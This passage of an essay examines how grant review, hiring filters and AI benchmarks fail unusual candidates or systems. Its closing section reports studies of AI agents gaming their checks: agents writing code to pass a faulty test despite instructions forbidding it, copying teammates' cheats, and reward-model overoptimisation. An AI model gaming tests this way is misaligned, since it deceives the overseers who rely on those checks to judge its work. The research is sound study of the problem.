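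How a lottery affects outliers depends on how low the funder sets the quality bar. The table uses the earlier example of a funder with 1,000 applications, 100 grants and scores that have a correlation of 0.5 with true value. The second column shows the winners' average true value, in standard deviations above the average application, and the others show the chance of a grant.

| Rule | Winners' average value | Truly best application | Ranked 110th by score | Ranked 200th by score | Ranked 400th by score |
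|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 by score | 0.88 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 80, plus 20 drawn from the next 40 | 0.87 | 64% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 drawn from the top 300 | 0.58 | 30% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 100 drawn from all 1,000 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Drawing lots among proposals near the cut-off costs almost nothing and is fairer to applicants who just miss it. It would suit the junior scientists who narrowly failed to win an R01, but it wouldn't help a proposal that reviewers ranked 200th, far below the cut-off.

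A wide lottery gives that proposal a real chance of funding, but it more than halves the chance for the best application, which reviewers usually rate highly. If value is heavy-tailed, as in the earlier example, the expected loss just from missing the best application roughly doubles, from nearly 7% to about 13% of what a perfect choice would yield. Neither design helps a proposal below the bar. If reviewers think an original idea is nonsense, they will exclude it before the draw.

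The stronger argument for lotteries may be that they save effort. Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated that Australian scientists spent 550 working years on the 3,727 proposals submitted to a national health research scheme in one year. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom modelled grant competitions in 2019 and found that when few applicants win, the effort spent on proposals can waste about as much scientific value as the grants produce. A lottery should reduce this waste because improving a proposal that already qualifies for the draw doesn't raise its chance of winning.

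New Zealand's lottery for Explorer Grants doesn't appear to have saved applicants time so far. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants, and 126 replied, only 39% of those invited. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, which may be because they still had to meet a quality threshold to enter it. While 63% accepted a lottery for these grants, only 40% wanted one for other kinds. Applicants who had won a grant supported the lottery more than those who had not.

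The British Academy has reported a more diverse group of applicants and winners since it began drawing lots, though other changes over that period could have contributed. Lotteries could eventually provide much better evidence, because the winners and losers of a draw differ only by luck. A funder that follows both groups can measure what its grants achieve and see what happened to good projects it did not fund.

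### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal whatever the others think. It is the champions rule with a limit on how often each reviewer can use it. The Villum Foundation in Denmark gives one to each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme, which looks for unorthodox ideas in science and engineering. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are, so they can't knowingly use a ticket on a friend or a famous researcher.

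A ticket lets a reviewer fund a proposal despite a low average score. A proposal with one mark of 10 and four 5s can win if the reviewer who gave the 10 thinks it the best in their pile. But a large funder may have too few grants to give every reviewer a ticket. Suppose a funder has 1,000 applications and 100 grants, each proposal has three readers, and each reviewer reads 30 proposals. The funder needs 100 reviewers, and giving each of them a ticket would use up all the grants. If it keeps 90 grants for ordinary ranking, only one reviewer in ten can have a ticket, and a divisive proposal is likely to have no reader with one. Tickets are more practical in a small programme where the whole panel reads every proposal.

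Having few tickets should lead reviewers to use them better, just as the vending machine workers made better changes when they could change only two orders per machine. But a reviewer can waste a ticket on a pet theory, and hiding the applicants' names doesn't prevent that. The closest test of the idea is the start-up accelerator's records, in which the companies with one enthusiastic judge failed more often but may have been worth more when they survived. Companies have market values within a few years, but a funder might have to wait decades to learn whether its tickets went to the right research.

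### Funding people for longer

Funders using these methods still judge proposals. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, instead chooses biomedical scientists and lets them decide what to work on. In the 1990s it appointed investigators for five years and usually renewed them at least once. Those who lost their appointment got about two more years of support while they looked for other funding. NIH grants typically ran for three to five years and paid for a specific project. An HHMI investigator could therefore drop a failing project, or spend several years on one that produced nothing, with less fear of having to close the laboratory.

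In a 2011 paper, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and relied on ordinary grants. They weighted the comparison group so that its members' earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI investigators. After their appointment, the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers among the 1% most cited. They also changed research topics more.

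The investigators also had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues read this as a sign of greater risk-taking, but the investigators also published 39% more papers overall. By a rough calculation, the share of their papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share that became major successes rose by about 40%. Taking more risks would normally increase both shares, so better resources or greater ability would explain the results at least as well.

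The main difficulty with the study is that the HHMI scientists may have been more able than the comparison group. HHMI tries to appoint scientists who are about to do their best work, and its advisers may have seen promise in unpublished results or in the quality of someone's ideas. Weighting by past publications can't account for that. If so, the HHMI group would have done better even on NIH grants. The study also can't separate the effect of longer funding from the effects of the money, feedback and prestige that came with it. A funder could remove the difference in ability by drawing lots among finalists for long appointments.

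Even if long appointments cause all of the difference, they help only the people the funder picks. A scientist like Sanger would benefit, because nobody would stop his support during a quiet decade. But Karikó's record in 1990 was too thin to make her an obvious choice. Judging people gives more weight to past success, which depends partly on earlier grants.

Long appointments also leave fewer openings. A funder that can support 500 scientists at a time makes 100 appointments a year if each lasts five years, but 50 if each lasts ten. With the longer appointments, a scientist it overlooks has half as many chances. In 2026, by contrast, NIH asked for comments on capping the number of project grants one scientist can hold, so that its money would reach more people.

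### Small funders who rely on judgement

A private donor can fund research without review panels. In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the scientist Patrick Hsu set up Fast Grants for research on COVID-19. The application took about half an hour, and the first applicants had an answer within 48 hours. In a later survey by the founders, 64% of recipients said their work would not have happened without the grant. Recipients had reason to credit the programme, and the survey left out rejected applicants. Still, the result suggests that established scientists with good ideas could not get money quickly elsewhere.

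Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, explained the reasoning for such grants in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". A funder that gives this way accepts many failures for the sake of a few great successes, as a venture capital firm does. Karnofsky did not want to require strong evidence, expert agreement or a written case that would convince an outsider. He wanted the people who knew a subject best to decide, with few others able to block them. He also did not make avoiding conflicts of interest a very high priority, because the best-informed people in a small field tend to know each other.

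Several funders of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI, take a similar approach. The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines its advisers' judgements in a way that favours projects at least one of them is excited about. Manifund gives chosen individuals budgets to spend as they see fit.

Applicants make two complaints about this kind of philanthropy that seem to contradict each other. The first is that they must either be legible, meaning easy for outsiders to assess with their usual tools, or tell a grand story about saving the world. A careful researcher with a modest, technical project has neither a famous employer nor a grand story. The second is that AI safety funders have no formal criteria, so applicants can't tell what funders want or why they were rejected.

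Both complaints can be true of the same funder. Someone who decides quickly and without fixed criteria will often rely on a familiar name, a friend's recommendation or an exciting story. These are also proxies, but they are unwritten, so insiders learn them through conversation while unknown applicants have to guess. Formal criteria would reduce that disadvantage, but applicants would soon learn to write for them, which is Müller's objection to more detailed criteria in European funding.

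A funder can publish its reasons without publishing a scoring scheme. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, did this at length in 2019. It recommended one grant of $28,000 to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about rational thinking to winners of mathematics olympiads. Critics of the grant could address the fund's argument for it because the fund had explained what it hoped to achieve.

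Evidence of results is harder to find. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 of the fund's early grants. Some had done better than he expected and a few had failed, but for about a quarter he found too little information to judge. His ratings were one person's opinion, and he didn't review rejected applicants. A funder that expects only rare successes would also need many more than 23 grants to show that its judgement is good.

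Small funders help outliers most when there are several of them and they disagree. If four funders each have an independent 20% chance of backing an unusual project, it has a 59% chance of finding at least one backer. If they share friends, donors and opinions, the chance could be as low as 20%. AI safety has few large donors, so an applicant who fails to convince one of them may have trouble convincing the rest.

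| Alternative | Failure it addresses | Failure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Staff discretion without paylines | Rigid cut-offs, and merits that the score omits | Favouritism and political influence, with few records of good proposals passed over |
| Categories in place of scores | False precision between similar proposals | Loss of real information, poorer feedback and unofficial rankings |
| Lottery near the cut-off | Arbitrary decisions between near-equals | Almost none, but it does nothing for proposals that reviewers misjudge badly |
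| Lottery above a low bar | Over-reliance on noisy rankings | Recognised exceptional proposals lose their advantage |
| Golden tickets | Averaging that buries one reviewer's insight | Pet projects, and luck in who reads the proposal |
| Long-term funding of people | Pressure for safe, quick results | Fewer openings, and more weight on past success |
| Small funders' judgement | Slow panels and demands for consensus | Unwritten proxies that favour insiders and good storytellers |

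## How hiring filters screen out unusual candidates

Research funders usually combine reviewers' opinions into one score. Employers more often use a series of filters, such as a required qualification, a CV check, a test and several interviews. They reject anyone who fails one, so a great strength at one stage can't make up for a weakness at another.

### Filters that everyone has to pass

Suppose a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of five filters, and the results are independent. The chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the employer rejects two thirds of good candidates, although each filter alone would reject only a fifth. Ten such filters would reject 89%.

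Real filters overlap because good qualities tend to go together. If the five filters always agreed, 80% of good candidates would pass. The overlap helps candidates less if their records are uneven.

Suppose an employer uses five filters, each of which tests one quality and rejects the bottom fifth of applicants, who are more than 0.84 standard deviations below average. Someone who is average on all five qualities passes. Someone who is four standard deviations above average on one quality, one below on another and average on the rest fails, despite having a much higher total score. If the qualities were independent, 59% of people who are exceptional on one would fail at least one of the other four filters.

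For some jobs, it is right to screen out candidates with a serious weakness. Jason Wei's essay *AI research is a max-performance domain* gives the examples of a football defender, who can lose a match with one mistake, and a pianist, who has to play the whole concerto well. Wei thinks AI research is different, because one important result every few years outweighs dozens of failed projects and poor skills in other parts of the job. Wei also thinks interviews suit such work badly, because they punish mistakes severely and don't capture the value of a great strength. Wei knows a top AI researcher who probably wouldn't pass a basic coding interview.

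This applies the distinction between strong-link and weak-link problems to the qualities of one person. Wei's evidence comes from researchers who succeeded and leaves out people with the same weaknesses who never produced anything important. An employer who dropped the coding interview would also hire some of those people.

The order of the filters also matters. Schumann, Lang and colleagues point out in *Making the Cut* (2019) that later stages of hiring, such as visits in person, are more informative than reading CVs but cost more. Employers therefore tend to reject most people at the stage where they know least about them, and an unusual candidate who would impress an interviewer usually doesn't get an interview. At one large American company, about 950 of every 1,000 applicants fail at the CV stage and about 45 more at later stages.

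### What employers say about their filters

The best-known evidence that automated filters reject qualified people is *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. It surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2020, at companies with at least 50 employees. Of those who answered the question, 88% said their hiring system filtered out qualified candidates for high-skilled jobs, and 94% said so for less skilled jobs.

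The question was about people who could do the job well but did not match every detail of its description. Only executives whose companies used recruitment software, 63% of the sample, answered it. "Yes" combined three answers (always, often and sometimes), and no more than 36% of executives chose any one of them.

An answer of "sometimes" supports only the weak claim that every metric makes mistakes. The executives also had no way to know how the rejected applicants would have performed. Their answers show that employers doubt their own criteria, but not how many good candidates those criteria screen out or whether human reviewers of the same applications would screen out fewer.

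Almost half of the executives (48%) said their companies' software filtered out candidates for less skilled jobs who had gone more than six months without work. Such a filter treats someone who was caring for a sick relative, or who moved for a spouse's military posting, the same as someone nobody wanted to hire. For less skilled jobs, 72% of employers reused an old job description with few or no changes. Fuller and colleagues argue that requirements pile up this way, and each new one removes more applicants.

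Employers often hire people who don't meet all the requirements they advertise. For less skilled jobs, 47% of executives said that half or fewer of their recent hires had met every requirement. This suggests that many of the requirements are not essential, although some employers may have hired weaker candidates because they couldn't find better ones.

The report's "hidden workers" include carers, veterans, former prisoners and people without degrees. Their backgrounds are unusual, but they may or may not be exceptionally able. In a second survey, of 8,720 current and former hidden workers, those who had looked for work averaged 25 job applications and 1.7 full-time offers over five years. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much worse they did than other applicants.

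Fuller and colleagues recommend searching for applicants who have the few skills a job needs, instead of excluding those with an employment gap or a missing credential. This would help someone with an uneven record, as long as the employer has identified the right skills.

### Why employers don't learn from the people they reject

An employer finds out within months if it has hired a poor worker, but usually never finds out if it has rejected a good one. If a company rejects everyone with a gap in their work history, it collects no evidence that could show the rule to be wrong.

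Even an employer that updates its estimates after every interview can underestimate unusual applicants for years. Suppose 10% of interviews with applicants from familiar backgrounds lead to a hire, compared with 15% for applicants from an unusual background, but the employer has interviewed only 20 of the unusual applicants. There is an 18% chance that it has hired one or none of them. If it hired one, it estimates their success rate at 5%, interviews only familiar applicants from then on, and so never corrects the estimate.

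If the employer had instead been lucky and hired five of the 20, it would have interviewed more people like them and discovered that the true rate was lower. An employer that always picks the highest estimate will therefore tend to correct its estimates when they are too high, but keep those that are unfairly low.

One solution is to add a bonus for uncertainty. In the example, the employer could rank each group by the top of its plausible range, roughly the estimate plus 1.96 standard errors. The familiar group's 10%, based on 1,000 past interviews, becomes 11.9%. The unusual group's 5%, based on only 20 interviews, becomes 14.6%, so the employer interviews more candidates from that group.

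If the next 100 interviews produce 15 hires, the group's estimated hiring rate rises to 13% and the employer keeps interviewing its members. If they produce only five, the estimate stays at 5%, but the top of the range falls to 8.9% and the employer stops. To learn this, the employer has made about five fewer hires than it would have made by interviewing familiar applicants.

### A hiring algorithm that explores

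Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a CV-screening algorithm on this principle. They used 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, made between January 2016 and April 2019. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Use the results of interviews from 2016 and 2017 to estimate each new applicant's chance of getting and accepting a job after an interview.
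2. Measure how far the applicant's recorded characteristics, such as degrees and work history, are from the average. Characteristics that vary little in the data get more weight.
3. Multiply this distance by 1.96 and add it to the estimated chance.
4. Choose the applicants with the highest totals for interview.
5. After every 100 applicants, add the new interview results to the data and recalculate. The bonus for a type of applicant shrinks as the data on that type grow.

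Li and colleagues compared this algorithm with the company's recruiters and with a standard algorithm that uses only the estimated chance. Each method chose the same number of applicants.

| | Recruiters | Standard algorithm | Algorithm with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of interviews that lead to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
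| Women's share of those chosen | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Both algorithms seem to have found more people the company would hire, but the standard one chose fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did. The bonus reversed that but lowered the hiring rate by about five percentage points. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black and Hispanic share under the bonus algorithm fell to 14%, still higher than the recruiters' share.

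The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues used the results of similar applicants whom the company did interview. If an algorithm would choose every applicant of a certain type, but recruiters had interviewed only one in ten of them, each of those interviews counted ten times.

This method fails if recruiters chose whom to interview based on strengths that the data don't record. The researchers think that unlikely, because recruiters hadn't met the applicants at this stage and saw little beyond the information in the data. They could also test this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden merit, the stricter ones should have chosen better applicants, but the people they chose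 were no more likely to get a job than those chosen by more lenient recruiters.

Some borderline applicants got an interview only because they were randomly assigned a lenient recruiter. Among them, those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to get the job than those with low scores. A simpler comparison of all interviewed applicants gave the same result. The recruiters' own preferences were almost unrelated to who was later hired. Similarly, the managers who overruled a hiring test gained nothing by it.

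These are good reasons to believe the algorithms would have raised the company's hiring rate, but the evidence on exceptional people is much weaker. The study counts an applicant as good if the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, so it can't distinguish a future star from an adequate employee, or correct for interviewers who undervalue unusual people. Only 296 people in the 2016–2017 data had performance ratings. An applicant also gets no bonus for an unusual strength that isn't among the recorded characteristics.

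The study also couldn't show the main advantage of exploring, which is learning over time. Neither algorithm clearly improved in the 16 months after the initial data. Li and colleagues therefore simulated a change in which Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until every one of them would have got the job. The algorithm with the bonus soon chose almost only Black applicants. The standard algorithm took much longer to adjust to the change because it had selected so few of them for interviews.

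### When many employers use the same tool

A candidate whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, but this helps less if the employers make the same mistakes. According to a 2023 report that Li and colleagues cite, 60% of the 100 largest American companies work with the same hiring analytics firm, HireVue.

Suppose a good but unusual candidate applies to five employers, and each screening tool has a 60% chance of rejecting them. Employers that share a tool always reach the same decision.

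| Tools used by the five employers | Average number of interviews | Chance of no interview at all |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent tools | 2 | 8% |
| Two tools, shared by three and two employers | 2 | 36% |
| One shared tool | 2 | 60% |

In every row, the tools are equally accurate and the candidate gets two interviews on average. But with one shared tool, the candidate gets either five interviews or none, and a fifth interview helps much less than a first. Nielsen expects this system-wide damage from any shared metric.

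*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. The ratio is 1 for the five independent tools in the table and 7.7 for the single shared one (60% divided by 7.8%).

The ratio is useful for detecting shared errors but is a poor measure of how many people they harm. If five employers shared a tool that wrongly rejected only 1% of candidates, the ratio would be 100 million, because independent tools would almost never all wrongly reject the same person. Any report of the ratio therefore also needs to include the share of people rejected everywhere.

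Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. On three algorithmic fairness datasets, training systems on the same data reliably raised the rate at which they all failed the same person, relative to the rate expected if they failed independently. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for group differences could miss much of it.

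Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects in experiments with CLIP, an image model, and RoBERTa, a language model. Systems shared more failures when developers left the original model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer than when they retrained the whole model for each task. Employers whose tools use the same language model may therefore make different mistakes, depending on how the vendors adapted it. But RoBERTa dates from 2019 and is far smaller than today's language models, and the failures in these experiments were wrong classifications, not real rejections by employers.

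Human recruiters share errors too, since many have the same prejudices and look for the same credentials, but they do so to different degrees. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of companies accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. An applicant whom one company treats unfairly has a better chance at another, but would lose that chance if both used the same biased tool.

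### Whether employers lose as well

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that even employers can lose by sharing a more accurate hiring tool. In their model, two companies each hire one person from the same pool. Each company ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same list. The companies then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked person still available.

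The theorem has two conditions:

- When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list.
- The company that chooses second does better if the other company used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each company would do best to use, no matter what the other company does. But if both companies use it, they hire worse people on average than if they had both relied on their recruiters.

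The reason is that a second opinion has value. If both companies use the algorithm, the one that chooses second has to take the second name on the list. With its own ranking, it might find a better person whom the algorithm had underrated. The algorithm's extra accuracy can be just enough to make up for this loss for one company. But a company that uses the algorithm also takes better people away from its competitor, and it ignores that harm when it decides. The same reasoning applies to a committee with two places to fill. Under the first condition, it should fill one, then meet again to rank the remaining candidates afresh.

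The loss from sharing a hiring algorithm can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates and errors that follow a bell curve, sharing the algorithm makes the hires about 4% less valuable. In another, with three companies and four candidates, the loss is about 0.2%. With some other kinds of error, the conditions for their result don't hold, and a company can even do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

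Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each company makes its best choice given what the others do, the total value of the people hired is at least half what it would be under the best possible combination of choices. This holds for any number of companies and sources of advice, as long as no candidate has a negative value.

The proof considers the people hired under that best combination. If at least half of their value comes from people now hired by companies earlier in the order, the present hires are worth at least half as much as the best ones. Otherwise, more than half of the value comes from people who are still available when their company's turn comes. The companies could then get at least that much value, on average, by switching one at a time to the advice they would use in the best combination. Since no company can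 do better by switching, their present hires must already be worth at least that much.

A guarantee of half is loose, and it concerns the total value of the people hired, so it doesn't protect an applicant whom every company rejects. It also assumes that every source of advice is more likely than not to rank any two candidates in the right order. A tool that consistently underrates people with unusual careers breaks this assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as such bias grows, and that with unlimited bias there is no limit to the loss.

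## How the same failures appear in AI evaluation

AI developers rank their systems much as employers rank applicants. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and score each system by the share of tasks it gets right. The score stands in for a broader quality, such as how useful or safe the system will be in real work. An outlier here can be an exceptionally capable system, a correct answer that the benchmark's designers didn't foresee, or a failure so rare that the test never triggers it.

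### When the scale runs out

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its hardest set, Tier 4, often by condensing several weeks of research into one question. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. At the time, Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved.

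Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best systems. The same ceiling effect hides differences between strong pupils. Two of the 43 problems now in Tier 4 are public and don't normally count, so Astra's score corresponds to 40 out of 41. Claude Fable 5, from the developer Anthropic, scored 90.2%, or 37 out of 41. If the two systems differed on only three problems, and Astra solved all three, that would still be weak evidence that Astra is better, because two equally good systems would split three such problems 3–0 one way or the other a quarter of the time.

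The scores of 5% and 97.6% come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven. By the launch, AI systems had together solved at most three problems. Even if they had also been right on all 12 corrected problems, they would have solved only 15 of the remaining 43, or 35%, so most of the rise is real.

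A saturated benchmark can still be useful for testing weaker systems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI systems 50 unpublished calculations from current theoretical physics. Astra solved 49, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download, solved 27.

Epoch AI has since built a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, systems try to settle 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026, with a budget of 300 dollars per problem. Astra scored 3% and the other four systems scored 0%. The test leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but it can't distinguish between those four systems.

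### When the answer key is wrong

Chandra and colleagues first thought Astra had failed several more of their physics problems. They then consulted the experts who had set those problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers turned out to be right.

Wrong answer keys limit the scores of the best systems. If e is the share of questions with a wrong key, then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × b

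where a is the system's accuracy on the sound questions and b is how often it gives the answer in the wrong key. A perfect system never gives that answer, so with 10 wrong keys in 100 questions it scores 90.

A worse system can score higher if it has learned the answer key's mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined reward models, which score other systems' answers and are often used to train them. One matched wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, perhaps because its training data included the benchmark. The table combines these two rates with invented accuracies.

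| System | Accuracy on 90 sound questions | Agreement with 10 wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 90.0 |
| Strong | 95% | 38% | 89.3 |
| Weaker, but trained on the key | 92% | 78% | 90.6 |

As AI systems improve, wrong answer keys account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. If 10 of a benchmark's 100 questions have wrong keys, a system that answers 70% of the other 90 correctly makes 27 real mistakes, and the wrong keys add at most 10 false ones. A system that answers 99% of those 90 correctly makes about one real mistake, and nearly all its other apparent mistakes come from the wrong keys.

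For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists recheck six physics benchmarks. On the three that used public exercises or problems of similar difficulty, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 apparent model errors to faults in the benchmark or its grading program. One program gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number.

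After corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The whole rise came from cutting the test from 202 questions to 116, since the number of correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91. The physicists also chose questions to recheck from those the model had always failed, which would not reveal wrong answers that had been marked correct.

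CMT-Benchmark, a test in condensed matter physics, provides better evidence. After physicists repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method.

Some correct answers fail because they are unusual. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports, and automatic tests check each solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a programmer who solved the problem with a different function name would fail.

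Those flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If they are all impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect system would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was already 80.9%.

Benchmark designers can make this problem worse by keeping only the questions that existing systems fail. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, and a system gets 90% of the other 970 right. It is marked wrong on 97 questions with correct keys and, if it never matches a wrong key, on all 30 of the others. A new benchmark made from those 127 questions would have wrong keys for about 24% of them, up from 3%.

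*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this pattern in image recognition, where about half of the best model's errors were on pictures where none of the accepted answers was correct. Correcting the labels changed the scores more than the rankings, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studied a test of identifying a word's meaning in a sentence. It concluded that wrong labels start to determine the ranking once the best systems are within a point of each other. After experts changed the labels on 211 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers on those questions and lost five.

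Nobody has checked most benchmarks this carefully. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI system to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major problems in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13% in mathematics and 42% in tests of safety and alignment, where grading is more complicated. The true figures could be lower because the AI system makes mistakes. On one coding benchmark, 58% of its findings matched faults that the maintainers had fixed independently, and some of the others were also real.

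### What an average hides

A benchmark score is normally an average, so rare disasters hardly affect it. Suppose system A makes an ordinary mistake on 5% of tasks. System B does so on only 3%, but on 1 task in 10,000 it deletes a customer's records. If an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm and a deletion does 10,000, A does an average of 0.05 units of harm per task and B does 1.03. B would usually score higher on a benchmark of 500 tasks, which would have only a 5% chance of triggering a deletion.

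If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The last column gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with seeing no failures.

| Trials | Chance of seeing at least one failure | Highest rate not ruled out after no failures |
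|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% |

Measuring the failure rate takes far more trials than detecting the failure. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, estimating it with a typical error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and so about a million trials. The grading also has to be extremely accurate. If a grading program wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, 30,000 trials will produce about 30 false alarms and three real failures.

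Testers need fewer trials if they know where failures are likely. Suppose the failure occurs only with an unusual kind of request, which makes up 0.1% of all requests and goes wrong 10% of the time. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but 29 trials with that kind of request give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. In a 2025 conference paper, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used a related method called importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made a rare output more likely, then corrected their estimate of the output's probability to account for having chosen those inputs deliberately. This worked better than random sampling on small language models.

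In another 2025 paper, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to forecast failures that a test is too small to reveal. They estimated each request's chance of producing a harmful answer and measured how the highest of these chances grew as they added requests. The growth was regular enough to forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many requests. The forecast assumes that real users will send the same mix of requests as the test, so it can miss dangers from kinds of requests the test left out.

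A failure that is rare in one setting can be common in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports an experiment in which only 2 of 314 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) cheated on a programming task when they had not seen any other agent's work. In another experiment, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully also cheated. More trials of the first experiment would have measured the low rate more precisely without revealing the high one.

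### Optimising against the score

Developers train AI systems to get high scores, which gives the systems many chances to exploit a flaw in the metric. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in early language models. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected or trained for answers that an imitation scored highly, and scored those answers with the original model. As this optimization increased, the original's scores rose at first and then fell.

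The simplest method they tested generates n answers and keeps the one that the imitation scores highest. The average score from the original model is then approximately

R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The quantity d measures how far the selected answers are from the system's usual ones, and α and β depend on the imitation. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best of 10 answers has a true score of 0.83. The true score rises to 1.00 for the best of 150, then falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000.

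Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, then confirmed it still worked at 60,000. Larger imitations with more training data allowed higher true scores. Independent bell-curve errors alone can't explain their results, because such errors would slow the rise in the true score but never reverse it. The main weakness is that the "true" score came from another model instead of people.

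Systems can also do well on a benchmark because they have already seen the answers. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce some SWE-bench Verified solutions or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the engineers considered almost impossible, and in one case it recalled a detail that the tests required but the description left out. Such recall raises a model's score just as skill would, but it doesn't help with a new program.

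Access to the questions does not always inflate a score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 it didn't. If OpenAI had trained the model on those 28 problems, we would expect the model to do better on them than on the other 20.

Vaid's experiments are the most direct recent evidence on cheating. They gave 20,111 agents programming tasks with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and agents could report the fault instead. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

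| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with an empty record, told that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had usually rejected | 34% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who saw them still cheated. Agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, 30% were cheating by the fourth round when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings.

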